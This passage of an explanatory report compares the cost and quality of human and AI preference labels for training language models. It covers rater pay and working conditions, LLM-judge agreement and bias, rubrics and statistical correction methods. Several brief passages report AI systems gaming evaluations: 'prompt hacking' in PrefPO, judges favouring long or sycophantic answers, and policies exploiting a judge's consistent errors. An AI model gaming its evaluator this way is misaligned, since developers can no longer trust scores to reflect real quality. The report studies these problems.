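| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |

A five-minute comparison therefore costs $1.25 at the survey's median wage and $29 at the top psychiatry rate. Many of these jobs also include writing difficult questions or correcting answers, so the rates aren't for rating alone.

Pay also varies by supplier. For roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs finds that the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Pay differs even more between countries. Mint's *An AI job boom?* (2026) reports on a researcher's interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia. Highly qualified specialists in rich countries could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, while people doing general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, normally received as little as A$6 a day.

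### Spending on people and spending on compute

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated the total 2024 revenue of the major data-labeling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Their estimate was about 3.1 times the compute cost of training that year's leading models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

The ratio overstates spending on human labeling relative to compute. It compares the labeling companies' entire revenue, from every customer and project, with the cost of only the final training run of each model. It excludes the cost of experiments, earlier research and building data centers. A laboratory could therefore spend more on people than on one training run and still spend far more on compute overall.

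Zhu and Kang also examine SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Its training used $360 of compute and 600 examples, which they value at $60,000. That value assumes a price of $100 per example, but even at $10 the examples would cost about 17 times as much as the compute. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, instead ask what it would cost to pay people to write a model's training text from scratch, a cost developers seldom pay.

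### Working conditions and what they do to the data

An advertised hourly rate usually covers only part of a rater's time. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% were paid for that time. The median worker was paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week. Counting eight unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the hourly rate to $11.76. At Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, workers in five countries told AlgorithmWatch that training and meetings were mostly unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes two estimates of actual hourly pay, around $4 and less than $5.

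Time limits and poor training directly affect raters' judgments. More than half of the surveyed workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey is small and a union helped run it, so the percentages may not hold for all US data workers. Still, Wen and colleagues' experiment showed that people often approve wrong answers they can't check.

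bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a communications expert whose client cut the time allowed per task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the number of workers. Her work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. The scoring rubrics kept changing, team leaders rarely answered questions, and her colleagues feared that a single poor score would end their contracts. Another worker's team of 30 learned by email that their two-year project was over. Both spoke anonymously, which makes their accounts hard to verify. Workers in the Chinese and Australian interviews had little right to appeal a bad assessment and didn't know whether a person or a program had made it.

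Raters who fear a reviewer they can't question have a reason to guess what the reviewer wants, and the developer may mistake the resulting agreement for a shared standard. Sudden dismissals also remove people who have learned the instructions.

According to bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over claims that included unpaid waiting time, misclassified contractors and psychological harm from disturbing material. Mercor has mainly answered questions about work quality. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media, in which workers said that colleagues often used AI secretly and lost their jobs for it. Mercor replied that its contracts prohibit this and that it removes anyone it catches. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor also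 makes contractors install time-tracking software. A company spokeswoman said that many of its experts feel responsible for making models accurate.

One contractor told 404 Media that they either chose outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Hidden test items can catch both behaviors. Suppose raters are normally right 84% of the time. If one in twenty chooses between two outputs at random, overall accuracy falls to 82%. If one in twenty instead picks the worse output 84% of the time, it falls to 81%.

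### Getting more from a fixed budget

Getting a second rating on an old pair costs as much as getting a first rating on a new one, so when the aim is to compare two prompts, the money is usually better spent on new pairs. Several raters per item make sense when each verdict has to be reliable, for instance in labels for testing an LLM judge. Even then, the developer can start with two raters and pay for a third only when they disagree. If two raters agree 73% of the time, this takes an average of 2.27 ratings per item and gives the same majority verdict as always using three.

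Experts should rate the items that need their expertise. Suppose one in five of the leasing assistant's replies concerns deposits, disability access or another legal matter. AITraining.jobs found that the highest median pay for law roles on any platform was $141 an hour. Sending all 780 comparisons to lawyers at that rate would cost about $9,200. Sending them only the legal ones, and the rest to generalists at $50 an hour, would cost about $4,400. A generalist may not recognize a legal problem, so replies should be assigned by the topic of the customer's message. The lawyers should also check a few randomly chosen replies from the generalists' group for legal problems that this rule misses.

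#### Asking about the most informative pairs

A developer can also save money by not collecting labels for pairs of responses where the reward model already predicts the rater's choice well. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label gives p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between the two responses' scores, where p is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first response. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so one label at 50% gives about as much information as five at 95%.

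Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, built this idea into DPO. Their method collects human preferences for pairs the model is uncertain about and trains the model on its own predictions for the rest. With about half as many queries, the model scored 0.35% higher on a set of standard tests than one trained with ordinary DPO. At the prices above, halving 100,000 comparisons would save about $208,000.

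They also proved a limit on the number of questions for a simplified version in which an output's score is a weighted sum of d features. The limit grows with d²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the best answer and any other, and hardly grows with the length of training.

The experiment used an existing dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, and the savings may be smaller with live raters. People often find the uncertain pairs hard and disagree about them, and may also take longer to judge them. The model's confident mistakes are a bigger danger. If it has learned to prefer the warm leasing reply with the wrong date, the method won't send that pair to human raters, and further training will reinforce the error. Having people rate a random share of the confident pairs would reveal such mistakes.

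### Preference labels from a model

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human rater. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) credits Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, with showing that a model can compare two outputs according to a list of written principles. The model's labels are then used to train a reward model or in DPO, as human labels would be.

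Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, tested what a fixed sum buys from people and from models. They made their AI-labeled data in three steps:

1. A model with 8 billion weights took on a randomly chosen persona and wrote a user's side of a conversation, or a text to summarize.
2. The same model wrote two candidate answers.
3. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the answers 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label.

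AI-labeled pairs cost about 1 cent each for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. The researchers priced human comparisons at $1.30 each, based on an earlier project's crowdworker costs. A hundred dollars therefore buys about 9,800 AI-labeled helpfulness pairs or 76 human-labeled ones. The researchers trained three open models on each kind of data, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO.

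Models trained on AI labels made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars spent, then stopped improving or got slightly worse. Human data helped little at those budgets. For helpfulness, it became competitive at $13,000, beating the best AI-labeled result for two of the three models. For summaries, it never matched AI labels. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human comparisons, recovered after about 6,000, and reached 53% after 12,000.

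These results compare whole datasets, so they don't isolate the difference between human and AI judgment. The AI-labeled answers came from a recent model, and the trained models imitated them before DPO, so some of the advantage may come from better text. The human data came from existing collections made under very different conditions, and one widely used collection did substantially worse than another even after cleaning. The LLM judge that scored the trained models may also favor the same kinds of answers as the one that labeled the data. The experiment is still a good reason to try AI labels first on a budget of a few hundred dollars.

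### Using an LLM judge to improve a prompt

AI preferences can also guide changes to a prompt. PrefPO keeps a pool of prompts and generates outputs from two of them at a time. An LLM judge compares the outputs against written criteria, without seeing the prompts, and explains what the weaker ones lack. Another model rewrites the losing prompt using that explanation, and the new version joins the pool.

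Singhal and colleagues ran their method, PrefPO, for 15 rounds on nine reasoning tasks, and it came first among the optimizers on four. On a harder set of instruction-following tasks, it scored 82.4%, compared with 84.5% for TextGrad, an earlier method. PrefPO's prompts grew to up to 4.7 times their original length, compared with 14.7 times for TextGrad's.

Some prompts satisfied the criteria without serving their purpose, which the researchers call prompt hacking. A separate LLM judge flagged this in 37% of PrefPO's prompts and 86% of TextGrad's. If the leasing criteria asked for a calendar date in every reply, a hacked prompt might add today's date to answers about parking. This is another reason to read the winning prompt before deploying it. The tests had right answers or automatic checks, so they don't measure how well the method handles tone.

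### Judges' agreement with people and their biases

A fair standard for an LLM judge is how often people agree with one another on the same items. Banerjee and colleagues had two team members label 50 comparisons per task and compared their labels with those from gpt-oss-20b, the judge that scored the trained models. The table gives agreement rates, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| Who is compared | Helpfulness | Summaries |
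|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| The judge and the first person | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| The judge and the second person | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| The judge and a newer, larger judge | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

The judge did slightly worse than a person on helpfulness and better on summaries. With only 50 items, though, each human figure has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points. The standard for summaries is also low, since a kappa of 0.21 means the two people agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. In a larger test, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's labels matched people's on 75.4% of sampled pairs for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness.

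Two raters with the same agreement rate can make very different mistakes. Different people have different biases, some of which cancel out, but a single model applies the same biases to all 100,000 pairs. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which LLM judges systematically favored long and sycophantic answers. Judges can also prefer an output because of its position, so Banerjee and colleagues shuffled the order. On average, 8% of their labeling judge's votes on helpfulness and 12% of its votes on summaries went against its own majority. Those figures include both the effect of order and ordinary randomness in the model's answers.

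Repeating and shuffling the question removes much of that inconsistency, but it can't remove a stable preference for length. A developer can test for this preference by adding useless sentences to a reply and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. A judge might also favor text that resembles its own, so using different models for writing and judging is safer.

### Rubrics and critiques

An expert can write a rubric once and have a model apply it to every output. Suppose a lawyer and someone from the leasing office agree on four criteria, and the judge gives each reply the points for every criterion it meets:

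| Criterion | Points | Warm reply, wrong date | Flat reply, correct date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct calendar date | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Leaves legal questions to staff | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names the right apartment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sounds welcoming | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Ten hours of the lawyer's time at $141 an hour would cost $1,410, however many replies the judge then scores. The points also make the experts' priorities explicit, which a bare preference doesn't. But the score leaves out any fault that nobody listed, and the judge can misapply a sound criterion. In this example, the judge needs a calendar to check the first criterion. Zhou and colleagues used a cheaper variant in which GPT-4 wrote five key features for each request and then scored answers by them, so both the rubric and the scores depended on GPT-4's judgment.

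AI can also write critiques to help people rate outputs. For the leasing reply, the AI might point out that two weeks from Thursday is 22 October, not 15 October, which a rater can check in seconds. How much this helps depends on whether raters check the critiques. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies contain an error, and the AI correctly identifies 70 of them but also objects to 90 sound replies. A rater who checks every objection finds the 70 errors. One who accepts every objection without checking also rejects the 90 sound replies. Either rater misses the other 30 errors if they rely on the critiques to find them all.

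The developer can measure how AI critiques affect raters' judgments by showing the critiques to half the raters and comparing the two groups on items with known answers. Asking raters for a verdict before and after they see the critique shows how often it changes their minds. This open use of AI differs from a contractor's secret use of a chatbot, where the developer pays a person's wage without knowing that a model made the judgment.

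### Testing a judge against expert labels

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. If 5% of the leasing assistant's replies fail, a judge that passes every reply is 95% accurate but finds no failures. The table compares this judge with a second one on 1,000 expert-labeled replies.

| | Passes everything | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found, out of 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Good replies wrongly failed, out of 950 | 0 | 57 |
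| Accuracy | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.51 |

The second judge is less accurate but far more useful. It finds 80% of the failures, and staff have to read only the 97 replies it flags, although more than half of those are fine. A developer should therefore report separately how many failures the judge finds and how many good replies it wrongly fails.

When failures are rare, it is hard to estimate the share of them that the judge finds. A random sample of 200 replies contains about ten failures, and if the judge finds eight, its true rate could be from about 44% to 97%. With 100 failures and 80 found, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. The developer can collect extra failures from complaints and earlier tests, as long as the overall failure rate still comes from a random sample. As with prompts, it is best to adjust the judge's instructions using some of the labels and test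 the judge on the rest.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Once the developer knows a judge's error rates, they can be used to correct its totals. The second judge finds 80% of failures and wrongly fails 6% of good replies. If it fails 8% of a new prompt's replies, the estimated true rate is:

(0.08 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.06) = 2.7%

This works only if the judge makes errors on the new replies at the same rates as before. Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption by having people label a random sample of the new replies. Frankel and colleagues give the formula for a training loss, and for an average it is:

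estimate = human average on n items + λ × (AI average on N items − AI average on the same n items)

Suppose an LLM judge picks prompt B for 66% of 10,000 messages. People rate a random sample of 200 of those messages and pick B for 59%, while the judge picks it for 68% of the same 200. With λ = 1, the estimate is 59 + (66 − 68), or 57%. On the sample, the judge picks B 9 points more often than people do, and the formula subtracts those 9 points from the judge's 66%. The sample must be random because the judge's bias on unusually hard messages, for example, may differ from its bias on the rest.

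λ sets how much weight the AI labels get. If the human and AI labels have equal variance and N is very large, the best λ is the correlation r between them, and the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times the variance from using the human labels alone. When both outcomes are equally common, an agreement rate of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

| Judge's agreement with people | Correlation | What 200 human labels are worth |
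|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 267 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 392 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1,053 |

At the agreement rates that Banerjee and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues report, millions of AI labels would thus make a human sample only about a third more valuable. The limit comes from the requirement that the estimate have no bias. Frankel and colleagues relax it by letting some of the judge's bias through in exchange for less random error. The best weight a for the human correction is:

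a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the judge's bias, and S is the variance in the human labels that the AI labels don't explain. With 200 human labels and a correlation of 0.5, S/n is about 0.0009. A bias of 9 points gives a weight of 0.9, so the method corrects nearly all of it. A bias of 2 points gives a weight of 0.31, and leaving most of it uncorrected cuts the typical error of the estimate from 3 points to 1.7. Nobody knows B exactly, so the method estimates it as training proceeds.

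Frankel and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ways of combining the two kinds of label when human labels are scarce. In their largest experiment, they trained a model with 3 billion weights, partly on UltraFeedback. That dataset's original ratings come from a language model, so this test may not show how well the method corrects toward human opinion.

Pooling human and AI-labeled data seems to work less well. When Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between the two, the mixture nearly always did worse than the better source alone. For summaries with Llama 3.1, the mixtures had win rates of 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for AI-labeled data. Pooling treats both kinds of label as equally trustworthy and doesn't use the human labels to find the judge's errors.

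### The case for and against replacing people

Price is the strongest argument for AI raters. Even at $1.30, a human comparison costs 67 to 130 times as much as an AI-labeled pair in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, and at $4.17 the ratio is more than three times as large. A model can also judge a new batch as soon as the policy has changed, without a contract or a six-week schedule. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, since on many tasks people agree with one another about as often as they agree with an AI judge, and some raters already use chatbots in secret.

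The argument against replacing human raters with AI is that a model makes some errors consistently. A developer can measure these errors with a human sample and subtract them from the results of an evaluation, but a policy trained on the model's scores learns to exploit them. Correcting the errors also requires human ratings, and new ones as the outputs change. How far a developer can replace people therefore depends partly on how strongly they will optimize the policy against the AI rater's scores.

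An AI judge's reliability also depends on whether it can do the task. If the policy and the judge lack the same knowledge, the judge may approve a wrong answer for the same reason that the policy wrote it. AI laboratories are paying for experts on such tasks. Mercor's chief executive says that demand from laboratories is three to four times what the company can supply, according to Dagens PS, though he has an interest in saying so. Routine work seems to be shrinking. All ten workers in the interviews that Mint published said they were getting less of it as AI improved, and that the remaining tasks were harder and took longer.
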